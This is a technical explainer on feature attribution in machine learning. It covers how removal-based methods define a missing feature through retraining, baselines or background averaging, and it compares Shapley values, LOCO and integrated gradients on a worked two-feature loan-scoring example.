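# Feature attribution when a model cannot leave inputs out: retraining, reference values and the choice of baseline

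## Why a missing feature has to be defined

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by giving a score to each of its inputs. A feature is a single input variable, such as an applicant's income, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence. The explained input is the case whose output needs explaining. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that decides on loans, where the attributions show how influential each feature was for one applicant. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point to legal pressure for explanations, citing the "right to explanation" in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the notices that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires when a lender turns someone down.

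Many attribution methods compare a model's output when a feature is present with its output when the feature is absent. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 methods that work this way, including several of the most widely used. The comparison is a natural one, like judging what an employee contributes to a company by looking at the profit on a day when she is absent.

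Most trained models can't run with an input missing, because they are mathematical functions that need a value for every feature. If a model takes income and home ownership, its output without income is undefined until someone decides what to put in place of income. Entering zero doesn't leave income out, since zero is a specific value that describes an applicant who earns nothing.

This decision is implicit even in the simplest models. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the obvious score for a feature is its coefficient times its value. Chen and colleagues note that this score is already a comparison with a feature value of zero. Comparing the applicant with a typical earner would require a different score, even though the coefficient is the same.

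### What the model settles and what it leaves open

Attribution methods require a value function, v(S), which assigns a number to each subset S of the features. Here, that number is the model's output when only the features in S are treated as known. A model with d features has 2^d subsets, so ten features require 1,024 values. The model itself supplies only the value for the full set.

Two yes/no features are enough to see the problem. Let x1 be 1 if an applicant has a high income and x2 be 1 if the applicant owns a home, and let the model award points according to

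f = 6·x1 + 4·x1·x2

A high income is worth six points. Owning a home adds four more, but only for applicants with a high income. The population looks like this:

| x1 (high income) | x2 (owns a home) | Share of cases | Output f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 |

The two features agree in 80% of cases, so each is decent evidence about the other. The input we want to explain is (1,1), a home owner with a high income, and the model's output for it is 10.

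There are four subsets, hence four values to find. With both features known nothing is missing, and v({1,2}) = 10. The other three are another matter:

| Subset | What is known | Outputs the model could give | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1,2} | high income, owns a home | 10 | 10 |
| {1} | high income | 6 or 10 | undefined |
| {2} | owns a home | 0 or 10 | undefined |
| ∅ | nothing | 0, 6 or 10 | undefined |

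If a missing feature can take only its two real values, in any proportion, then v({1}) can be any number from 6 to 10, and v({2}) and v(∅) can each be any number from 0 to 10. The formula for f doesn't narrow these ranges. The population shares don't narrow them by themselves either, because an analyst can ignore the shares or use them in more than one way.

Covert and colleagues set two conditions on an acceptable answer. When every feature is present, the stand-in for the model should normally reproduce the original output. Once a feature is removed, its actual value must not affect the result. Several image methods fail the second condition because they "remove" part of a picture by blurring it. A blurred mountain is still visibly a mountain, so the output continues to depend on the pixels that were supposed to be removed. Many techniques still qualify, since the same paper lists fourteen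 ways of removing features and most of them meet both conditions.

### The Shapley value

Even if someone has supplied all four numbers, we still have to turn them into two scores. A feature's score could be the drop from removing it from the full set or the gain from adding it to the empty set, but in general these disagree. In the example, owning a home adds four points for a high earner and nothing for anyone else, so its contribution depends on which features are already included.

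The most popular way of settling this comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups share what they earn together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for paying the members of a group when v(S) records what each subset of them could earn on its own. Line the members up in a random order, let them join one at a time, and credit each with the change in v on joining. A member's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For features, it is

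φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φi is the score of feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features ahead of it and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

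φ1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ2 = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({1})]

People choose this rule over others because of its axioms, the properties that a fair division ought to have. The usual four are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set, so no credit is left over.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
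- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four for every v. To prove this for two features, we can write v as v(∅) plus three pieces: an amount a = v({1}) − v(∅) that appears whenever feature 1 is present, an amount b = v({2}) − v(∅) that appears whenever feature 2 is present, and an amount c = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) that appears only when both are. In the first piece feature 2 is a dummy, so by efficiency all of a goes to feature 1, and likewise all of b goes to feature 2. In the third piece the features are interchangeable, so each gets c/2. Additivity then forces φ1 = a + c/2, which rearranges to the formula above.

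Each step of that argument uses v({1}), v({2}) and v(∅) as known quantities, and the argument doesn't help to find them. Sharper versions of the theorem also take v as given. For example, Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that one needn't consider all conceivable games, since the axioms fix the answer for a single game when applied to the games generated by its own subgames.

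### One theorem, many unique answers

It's easy to see how much hangs on the undefined numbers. In the lending example, hold v({1}) at 6 and v(∅) at 0, and let v({2}) vary. The two scores become

φ1 = 8 − v({2})/2 and φ2 = 2 + v({2})/2

If v({2}) is 0, income gets 8 points and home ownership gets 2. If v({2}) is 6, they get 5 each. If v({2}) is 10, income gets 3 and home ownership gets 7, and the ranking has turned over. Every one of these pairs satisfies all four axioms, and every one is the unique pair that does so for its own v. (Holding the other two values still is artificial, since a real definition of missingness would usually move all three at once. But the model, the applicant and the axioms were the same throughout.)

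*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made Shapley values standard in machine learning by introducing SHAP, now the best-known method of this kind. The paper proves that only one set of additive scores has three desirable properties "for a given simplified input mapping". That mapping is the rule that turns a list of present and absent features into something the model can evaluate, so the theorem assumes a definition of missingness.

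One of Lundberg and Lee's three properties is confusingly named missingness. It requires only that a feature absent from the original input score zero, and doesn't specify how to compute an output when a feature is missing. Because most models can't handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, Lundberg and Lee separately defined the output for a subset of features as the model's average output given the values of those features. That average is hard to compute, so they also offered approximations that assume the features are independent or the model is linear. These choices may all be sensible, but they don't follow from the uniqueness theorem.

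Sundararajan and Najmi explain the confusion by distinguishing f, the model people want to understand, from v, the function the axioms are about. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero for a feature that never changes v. Readers naturally take the axioms to be about f, so they expect a zero for any feature the model never uses. But if v depends on how features are related in the data, a feature that f ignores can still change v.

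Sundararajan and Najmi concluded in their preprint that the variety of Shapley values in use renders the uniqueness result "meaningless". They changed this to "inapplicable" in the version published in 2020, which seems fairer. The theorem holds for each game v, but it can't justify choosing one v over another, and for a while much of the literature relied on it as though it could. *The Explanation Game* makes a similar complaint, that papers concentrated on the axioms and fast computation while offering little justification for the games they used. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that fixing the mathematical problems introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning, and that Shapley values may not suit what people want from an explanation anyway.

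### Could a different method avoid the question?

A removal-based method has to define a missing feature even if it doesn't use Shapley values or measures something other than the prediction. Covert and colleagues split every such method into three independent choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results as scores. Changing the second or third choice therefore still leaves the first to be made.

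Using a simpler summary doesn't avoid the problem. One method might score income by the drop in output when income alone is removed. In the example that is 10 − v({2}), but v({2}) is undefined. Another might score income by what it achieves alone, v({1}) − v(∅), but both terms are undefined. Changing the behaviour being measured doesn't help either. One could measure how much worse the model predicts repayment when income is hidden, for one applicant or across a whole dataset, but computing that error requires a prediction with income hidden. Both of the later choices therefore depend on an output that only the first can supply.

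IME, QII, SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP all explain individual predictions with Shapley values. In the classification by Covert and colleagues, they differ only in how they remove features, so the same theorem can be used to justify all five even though they give different scores. The removal method also changed between versions of IME. The 2009 version trained a separate model for each subset of features, while the 2010 version kept one model and drew the missing values uniformly from their possible range.

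It is hard to say how much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from how they treat missing features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge that for Shapley methods the value function is "often the most consequential modelling choice". They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But the six methods also differ in other ways, so their treatment of missing features can't be assumed to explain the low correlation by itself.

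Some researchers now state explicitly how they define a missing feature. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) gives its "feature removal convention" alongside its definitions, names the main alternative in a remark, and notes that its estimation procedure works under either. It is probably right to treat missingness as a setting that the analyst has to choose and report, but this doesn't determine which setting to choose.

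Most techniques in use define a missing feature in one of three ways. In the example, v({2}) is the score assigned to a home owner whose income is unknown. The first way to get this score is to train a new model that never receives income and use its output for a home owner. The second keeps the original model and substitutes reference values for income, taken from a single chosen case or from a sample of cases, whether or not those incomes are typical of home owners. The third also keeps the original model, but averages its output over the incomes likely for a home owner.

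## Retraining the model on every subset of features

To get a model that never receives income, we delete the income column from the data and retrain on the same labels (the known outcomes the original model learned from). The new model has no input for income, so nobody has to choose a number to put in its place. The same method works for any other subset of features.

Supporters of retraining argue that a feature is truly absent only when the model has been trained without it. The original model treats even a zero as an income, whereas a model trained without the income column is fitted to predict as well as possible from the other features. In our population, those features still carry quite a lot of information about income, since most home owners earn well. Each retrained model also runs only on real applicants, never on one pieced together from two others.

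Retraining also matches the practical decision of which features to collect. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, give the example of hospital administrators who want to know which measurements to take for predicting patient outcomes. A hospital that stopped taking a measurement would presumably build a new model without it and want to know how much worse that model was.

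Some researchers treat retraining as the real definition and other approaches as approximations. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, describe KernelSHAP, which replaces left-out features with values drawn from the data, as a way to approximate retraining when refitting takes too much computation. Lundberg and Lee might not agree, since they defined v(S) as an average output of the original model.

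### The example with ideal refits

Suppose each refit is ideal, meaning that it has enough data and flexibility to find the best predictions available from its features. Under the usual squared-error penalty, the best prediction for a group of cases is the group's average label. This is because the expected penalty

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

where Y is the label and c is the prediction, is smallest when c = E[Y]. Suppose also that the labels average exactly what f awards to each kind of applicant. The values for our applicant are then

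v(∅) = 0.4·10 + 0.4·0 + 0.1·6 + 0.1·0 = 4.6

v({1}) = (0.4·10 + 0.1·6) / 0.5 = 9.2

v({2}) = (0.4·10 + 0.1·0) / 0.5 = 8

v({1,2}) = 10

A home owner of unknown income gets 8 points because 80% of home owners have a high income and get 10, while the rest get nothing. The Shapley values are

φ1 = ½ (9.2 − 4.6) + ½ (10 − 8) = 3.3

φ2 = ½ (8 − 4.6) + ½ (10 − 9.2) = 2.1

They add up to 5.4, the gap between this applicant's 10 points and the population average.

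A simpler option is to leave out one feature at a time. Dropping income lowers the applicant's score by 10 − 8 = 2 points, and dropping home ownership lowers it by 10 − 9.2 = 0.8. These add up to only 2.8. The other 2.6 points come from information that the two features share, which the model can still get from either one when the other is gone. Leave-one-out credits neither feature with these points, whereas the Shapley value splits them equally, giving income 2 + 1.3 = 3.3 and home ownership 0.8 + 1.3 = 2.1. Much of the disagreement among people who retrain is about how to assign the shared points.

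### From linear regression to single predictions

Attribution by retraining began with linear regression, where refitting takes little compute. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, wanted to compare the importance of correlated predictors. A common method splits up R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, by giving each predictor its standardised coefficient times its correlation with the outcome. But this can give a useful predictor a negative share.

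For example, say two predictors have correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with the outcome and 0.8 with each other. Together they explain 45% of the variance, but this split gives 60% to the first and −15% to the second, even though the second explains 9% on its own. We can instead fit a regression on every subset, use its R² as v(S) and compute Shapley values, which are 36% and 9%. Adding a predictor never lowers the R² of a least-squares fit, so no predictor can get a negative score. Statisticians had been dividing R² this way since at least 1991, at first without recognising that the shares were Shapley values.

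Those scores describe accuracy over a whole dataset, so they can't explain why one applicant got 10 points. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja explained individual predictions with the original version of IME (the Interactions Method for Explanation), which compared the separate models' predictions instead of their accuracy. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, the value of a subset S is f_S(x_S), where f_S is the model fitted on the features in S and x_S contains the values of those features in the input being explained. The scores of 3.3 and 2.1 above are of this kind.

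### Leaving out one feature at a time

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, skips most of the subsets and offers statistical guarantees for the few comparisons it makes. (A covariate is just a feature.) *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed the following procedure. Split the data in half, use one half to fit a model f with every feature and a model f₋j without feature j, and compare their errors on a new case:

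Δj = |y − f₋j(x)| − |y − f(x)|

A positive Δj means that losing feature j made the prediction worse. LOCO therefore compares accuracy even when it looks at a single case.

We don't yet know the outcome y for a new case, so the procedure first uses conformal prediction to build a range that should contain it. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from the model's errors on other data. The procedure then computes Δj for every y in the range. With 90% ranges, the resulting intervals contain the true Δj for all features at once at least 90% of the time, assuming only that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. But the 90% is an average over cases, so it may not hold for applicants like ours.

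A test of this used 1,000 simulated cases with six features, three of which affected the outcome. Many intervals for those three lay entirely above zero, and these occurred where the feature had a substantial effect. The intervals for the other three features all contained zero.

LOCO can also measure importance across all cases, by testing whether the mean or median of Δj is above zero in the second half of the data. The paper's simulation of this test had 200 cases and 500 features, of which only five mattered. A lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, kept 17 features. Refitting without each of these in turn gave intervals well above zero for the five that mattered and close to zero for the other 12.

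This is good evidence that LOCO can screen out irrelevant features, at least when the features are independent, as they were in both simulations. But the inference applies only to the models fitted on the first half of the data. A different random split would produce different models and perhaps a different list of important features.

### Shapley values with confidence intervals

Williamson and Feng combined the Shapley value with this kind of inference. Their Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM) defines v(S) as the best accuracy any model could achieve in the whole population using only the features in S. The analyst can measure accuracy by R², by the share of cases classified correctly, or by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The refitted models serve only to estimate v(S).

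The procedure samples some subsets, refits a model on each, measures its accuracy on held-out data and solves a weighted regression for the scores. Its confidence intervals account for error from both limited data and skipped subsets. Testing whether a feature has no importance is harder, because the true score of such a feature is at the edge of the possible range, where the usual error formula fails. Williamson and Feng therefore split the data again and test against a small threshold.

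Scores for accuracy can look quite different from scores for a prediction. In our example, a model with no features has a mean squared error of 22.44. This falls to 1.28 with income alone, to 10.88 with home ownership alone and to zero with both. Ideal refits give these scores:

| What the scores divide | Income | Home ownership | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This applicant's prediction, Shapley | 3.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
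| This applicant's prediction, leave-one-out | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Squared error over the population, Shapley | 16.02 | 6.42 | 22.44 |
| Squared error over the population, leave-one-out | 10.88 | 1.28 | 12.16 |

Home ownership gets 39% of the Shapley credit for this applicant's prediction but only 29% of the credit for accuracy, partly because it makes no difference for low earners, who are half the population.

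Williamson and Feng tried SPVIM on the records of 4,000 intensive-care patients, using 37 features to predict death in hospital. They ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, then compared the two feature rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.71 for SPVIM, 0.37 for SHAP and 0.39 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each case. SPVIM also gave similar scores to the minimum, mean and maximum of the same measurement, while SHAP and LIME gave them widely different scores.

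Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP and LIME are poor substitutes if you want importance in the population. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the SHAP scores were wrong about the fitted models. Trees and neural networks may rely on different features, and if they do, faithful explanations of them should differ. SPVIM is meant to estimate a quantity that doesn't depend on the algorithm used, so we should expect its rankings to agree more.

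The SPVIM intervals in the hospital study were also quite wide, and they apply to averages over many patients. One can narrow the population to a subgroup, but the uncertainty grows as the subgroup shrinks. For a single case, Williamson and Feng consider valid inference "difficult, if not impossible". So our applicant can't use SPVIM's intervals to judge how far to trust the 3.3 and the 2.1.

### What to do with duplicate features

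Suppose the lender's data contain income twice, because two agencies report the same figure. We can drop either copy without losing anything, so leave-one-out gives both copies zero. Home ownership still gets 0.8 and now ranks as the most important feature. The zeros make sense if the lender is deciding whether to keep paying the second agency, but many readers would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter.

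Williamson and Feng point out that Shapley averaging fixes this. Each copy of income gets credit in the orders where it comes before the other copy, which is half of them. In the example, each copy gets about 1.87 and home ownership gets about 1.67.

However, the fix also shifts credit from home ownership to income, even though the data contain no new information. The two copies of income now have 3.73 points between them, up from 3.3 for income alone, and home ownership has dropped from 2.1 to 1.67. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give an extreme case in which an outcome depends on one feature, with coefficient β and variance 1, but the data contain d identical versions of it. LOCO gives each version zero, and the Shapley value gives each version β²/d, which is also close to zero if d is large. They say that Shapley averaging does not solve the problem of correlated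 features.

When v(S) measures squared-error accuracy, a Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores, taken over the full model and all the smaller ones. In the table above, income's 16.02 is halfway between 10.88, the loss from dropping it when home ownership is also available, and 21.16, the loss from dropping it when it is the only feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman also question this averaging, asking why anyone should care about the smaller models, most of which predict badly. A LOCO score is easier to interpret because it measures how much worse predictions get without the feature.

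Their own recommendation is a modified LOCO. In a linear model, the LOCO score for feature j is

βj² · E[(Xj − E[Xj | other features])²]

The second factor is the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, and it shrinks as correlation grows. Dividing by it leaves βj², which doesn't depend on the correlation. This helps when features are strongly but not perfectly correlated. With an exact duplicate, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the correction doesn't work for the two copies of income.

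I doubt that any formula can settle who owns the shared 2.6 points.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) argue in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that whether to credit correlated features for the information they share depends on the purpose. Someone choosing which features to collect should treat shared information as redundant, as LOCO does. Someone asking which inputs carry the signal may want to credit several correlated ones. Their examples include genes whose activity rises and falls together, where researchers want to know which groups of genes carry the signal, not only which gene adds something beyond all the others.

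### A refitted model is a different model

An applicant who asks why the lender's model awarded 10 points is asking about that model, but v(∅), v({1}) and v({2}) come from other models, which the lender never used. Covert and colleagues note that, in general, the predictions of separate models trained on smaller subsets don't depend on the original model. Retraining scores therefore describe the data and the learning procedure.

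This matters most when the deployed model has a fault. Suppose high earners who don't own a home do as well as those who do, so that their labels average 10 and the lender's model is wrong to give them 6. Refitting on the labels now gives v(∅) = 5, v({1}) = 10, v({2}) = 8 and v({1,2}) = 10. The Shapley values become 3.5 and 1.5, and the leave-one-out score for home ownership is zero. But the lender's model still takes four points off any high earner who doesn't own a home, and an auditor who relied on the leave-one-out score would miss this.

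Supporters of retraining can reply that they never meant to explain the deployed model. Williamson and Feng, for example, present SPVIM as a complement to methods that interpret a particular fitted model. That is a fair defence of SPVIM, but the objection still applies when the goal is to explain or audit a model already in use.

Another reply is to fit the new models to the deployed model's outputs instead of the labels. People often confuse this with retraining, because both involve fitting extra models on subsets of features. With squared error and ideal fits, the targets are

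- Retraining on labels: E[Y | x_S], the average outcome for cases that share the known features.
- Regression on outputs: E[f(X) | x_S], the average output of the deployed model for those cases.

They coincide if the deployed model predicts the average outcome perfectly, and they differ when it makes mistakes. With the faulty model above, regression on outputs restores the values 4.6, 9.2, 8 and 10, and home ownership's leave-one-out score returns to 0.8, so the fault is visible again. Covert and colleagues therefore list retraining separately from surrogate models, which learn to match the original model's outputs when features are missing. Regression on outputs is a way of doing conditional averaging.

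The objection has less force against models that need no fitting. TabPFN is a neural network for tables that was trained beforehand on about 10 million synthetic datasets and takes the training data as part of its input. To leave out income, we delete that column from the table and run the same network again. Rundel and colleagues use this to compute both Shapley values and LOCO scores with exact retraining. The network's weights never change, so it is hard to call the result a different model. The version they used had a recommended limit of 1,024 training cases.

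### Noise from seeds and tuning

Two neural networks trained on the same data can give different outputs because they started from different random weights. Tuning adds more variation. If we choose poor settings for the model without income, its predictions will be worse and income will look more important than it is. Every retraining score is a difference between fitted models, so the scores include this variation.

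Suppose each of the four values in our example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The leave-one-out score for home ownership is the difference between two of these values, so its standard deviation is about 0.71. With a true score of 0.8, it would be negative about 13% of the time. The Shapley value for home ownership averages two such differences, which reduces its standard deviation to 0.5. Its true score is 2.1, so it would almost never have the wrong sign.

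Analysts can reduce the noise by tuning each refit separately and averaging over several seeds. In the hospital study, Williamson and Feng chose settings by cross-validation and averaged five neural networks at a time. Even so, among the summaries of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, the mean scored highest with the trees and the maximum scored highest with the networks. But that comparison changed the whole learning algorithm, so it doesn't show how far the scores would move if only the seed changed.

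## Filling the gap with reference values

The lender can avoid this noise by keeping its model and filling in a reference value for each missing input. The value can come from one chosen case, called the baseline, or from each row of a background sample in turn.

The main advantage of reference values is that every number comes from the deployed model. An auditor only needs to run that model, and each extra subset of features requires some predictions instead of a training run. Faults in the model also stay visible. Changing "owns a home" to "doesn't" in our applicant's file lowers the output from 10 to 6, which reveals the four-point penalty that refitting on the labels hid.

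Substitution also never credits a feature the model doesn't use, because replacing that feature's value can't change the output. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of its ten features, and the other seven scored zero. This guaranteed zero is useful to anyone checking whether a model uses an applicant's sex, for example, though some researchers think an unused feature can deserve credit.

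### A single baseline

With a baseline b, the value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄)

where the features in S keep their values from the explained input x, and the rest (written S̄) take their values from b. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting scores Baseline Shapley. In the lending example, let the baseline be (0,0), an applicant with a low income and no home. The formula for f now supplies all four values:

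| What is known | Input the model receives | v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both features | (1,1) | 10 |
| high income | (1,0) | 6 |
| owns a home | (0,1) | 0 |
| nothing | (0,0) | 0 |

φ1 = ½ (6 − 0) + ½ (10 − 0) = 8

φ2 = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (10 − 6) = 2

Income gets a score of eight, which is the six points it adds alone plus half of the four-point bonus. Home ownership gets a score of two, the other half of the bonus. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so they explain the difference between our applicant's 10 points and the zero points an applicant with neither advantage would get.

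Sundararajan and Najmi wanted a uniqueness result about the model f, since the usual theorem is only about v. The four standard axioms aren't enough for this, because infinitely many methods satisfy them when features vary continuously. Two more axioms close the gap:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the scores unchanged. A temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.
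- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature in the explained input never lowers its score.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six, subject to some technical conditions. The proof turns attribution into cost sharing, an older economics problem of dividing the cost of a joint project among people who each demand some amount of it. In cost sharing, the baseline is zero, demands are never negative, and the cost never falls when someone demands more.

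An attribution problem needn't look like that, but scale invariance lets us shift every feature so that its baseline value is zero, and flip the sign of any feature whose explained value is then negative. The output may still fall as some feature rises. If the model's slopes are bounded, we can choose a large enough constant c and write

f(x) = [f(x) + c·Σxi] − c·Σxi

The bracket and the last term never decrease as a feature increases, so each is a valid cost function. The scores for f are the bracket's scores minus the last term's, by linearity (additivity, extended to multiples of a function). Friedman and Moulin had already shown in 1999 that the six axioms allow only one way of sharing such costs.

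Sundararajan and Najmi's statement of the result for attribution omits efficiency, but the result does not hold without it, because a method that doubled every Baseline Shapley score would satisfy the other five axioms.

The theorem takes the baseline b as given, so the analyst has to choose it and can fit it to the purpose of the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant may want an explanation in terms of things she can change, such as a missing high school diploma. Setting the baseline's age to her own guarantees that age, which she can't change, scores zero.

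### Integrated gradients

Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving all the features together in small steps. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from b to x and adds up the gradient (the rate at which the output responds to each feature) along the way:

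IGi = (xi − bi) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xi dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input being explained. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σ (xi − bi)·∂f/∂xi, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), as they do for Baseline Shapley.

The gradient at x can miss an important feature if the model's output has levelled off there. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its single feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients captures this increase because its path from 0 to 2 includes the range where the output rises.

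To use the method on the lending example, we have to let x1 and x2 take values between 0 and 1, which makes little sense for yes/no features but works in the formula. The gradients are 6 + 4·x2 for income and 4·x1 for home ownership. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1) both features equal α, so

IG1 = ∫₀¹ (6 + 4α) dα = 8

IG2 = ∫₀¹ 4α dα = 2

These match Baseline Shapley, because both methods split the product x1·x2 equally here. They can disagree on other functions. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), with baseline (0,0) and explained input (1,3). The output goes from 0 to 1. Everywhere on the straight line x1 is the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the whole point. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half a point, since neither can raise the minimum alone and whichever arrives second gets the credit. (Sundararajan and Najmi report Baseline Shapley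 scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function at (5,1), but their own definition gives a half each there too.)

If x1 now rises from 1 to 4, the output rises to 3, but x2 becomes the smaller number, so the integrated-gradients score for x1 falls from 1 to 0. This violates demand monotonicity. However, integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which Baseline Shapley does not. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are in proportion to the feature values. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5,1), where the output is 216, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

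If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity in Sundararajan and Najmi's list of axioms, integrated gradients becomes the only method that satisfies the list. So each method is unique relative to its own list, and it's hard to see what would make one list correct. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer for the minimum function.

Their own uniqueness claims have held up less well. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point to published counterexamples and offer four replacement theorems, one of which uses linearity, efficiency, dummy and a condition called symmetric monotonicity.

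The two methods can also be compared geometrically, using a box with b and x at opposite corners. Baseline Shapley averages over every route from b to x along the edges of the box, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. If we split each feature's move into small steps and treat each step as a separate feature, the Shapley value's random routes get closer to the diagonal as the number of steps grows. For a smooth model, the scores approach those of integrated gradients.

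In practice, the kind of model often determines which method to use. Integrated gradients needs gradients, so it can't explain ensembles of decision trees. It takes little computation for neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the exact total, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Baseline Shapley needs 10,000 model calls to follow a single ordering of the pixels in a 100-by-100 image. It also runs the model on images that mix pixels from the original and the baseline, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline uses dimmed copies of the original.

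Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find faults in networks. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed associated the word "charles" with yes/no questions. In a chemistry network, a flaw in the architecture caused several atoms in a molecule to receive identical scores despite having different neighbours.

### Averaging over a background sample

When no single baseline stands out, an analyst can use many. Marginal averaging takes K rows of data, b¹ to bᴷ, fills the gaps from each in turn and averages the outputs:

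v(S) = (1/K) Σk f(x_S, bᵏ_S̄)

The known features play no part in choosing the replacements.

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) illustrates the reason for this with a moving company that uses software to screen job applicants. The software receives gender and lifting ability, which are correlated, and approves 20% of women. Replacing every woman's gender with a random value leaves that rate unchanged, while replacing her lifting ability with a random value increases it by 20%. An analyst couldn't have determined from the correlation alone which of the two inputs the software was using. The difference matters legally because an employer might be able to defend selecting for lifting ability as a business necessity.

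However, replacing one feature at a time often doesn't change a model's prediction. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no replacement of a single feature could change the prediction. Their method, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), therefore replaces sets of features together and combines the effects with the Shapley value.

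KernelSHAP, the version of marginal averaging from Lundberg and Lee, finds the scores by fitting a linear regression to v, with one yes/no variable per feature to record whether that feature is known. A subset of size s gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d,s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d,s) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, and the method can save time by sampling subsets. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the regression to fit those two values exactly.

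Suppose the background sample for the lending example has the same proportions as the population. Half the rows have a high income and half own a home, so

v(∅) = 4.6

v({1}) = 0.5·10 + 0.5·6 = 8

v({2}) = 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 = 5

v({1,2}) = 10

φ1 = ½ (8 − 4.6) + ½ (10 − 5) = 4.2

φ2 = ½ (5 − 4.6) + ½ (10 − 8) = 1.2

The total is 5.4, the same as with ideal refits, but the refits attributed 3.3 to income and 2.1 to home ownership. The split differs because the refitted models reflect the fact that 80% of home owners have a high income, while marginal averaging uses the population's rate of 50% even for a home owner whose income is unknown.

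These scores are also the average of the Baseline Shapley scores for each row of the background sample. To prove this, let vₖ(S) = f(x_S, bᵏ_S̄) be the value function for row k, so that v is the average of the vₖ. Let w(S) be the weight of subset S in the Shapley formula. Then

φi(v) = Σ_S w(S) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

= Σ_S w(S) · (1/K) Σk [vₖ(S ∪ {i}) − vₖ(S)]

= (1/K) Σk φi(vₖ)

The last step only swaps the order of the two sums, which is allowed because w(S) doesn't depend on the row. For the four kinds of applicant, in the order of the population table, the average comes to

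φ1 = 0.4·0 + 0.4·8 + 0.1·0 + 0.1·10 = 4.2

φ2 = 0.4·0 + 0.4·2 + 0.1·4 + 0.1·0 = 1.2

The proof requires all the missing features to come from the same row. Drawing each one separately from its own column gives different results whenever the missing features are related. In the example, v(∅) would be 4 instead of 4.6. Sundararajan and Najmi describe QII as drawing features separately, but Datta and colleagues define it as drawing all the features in a set jointly.

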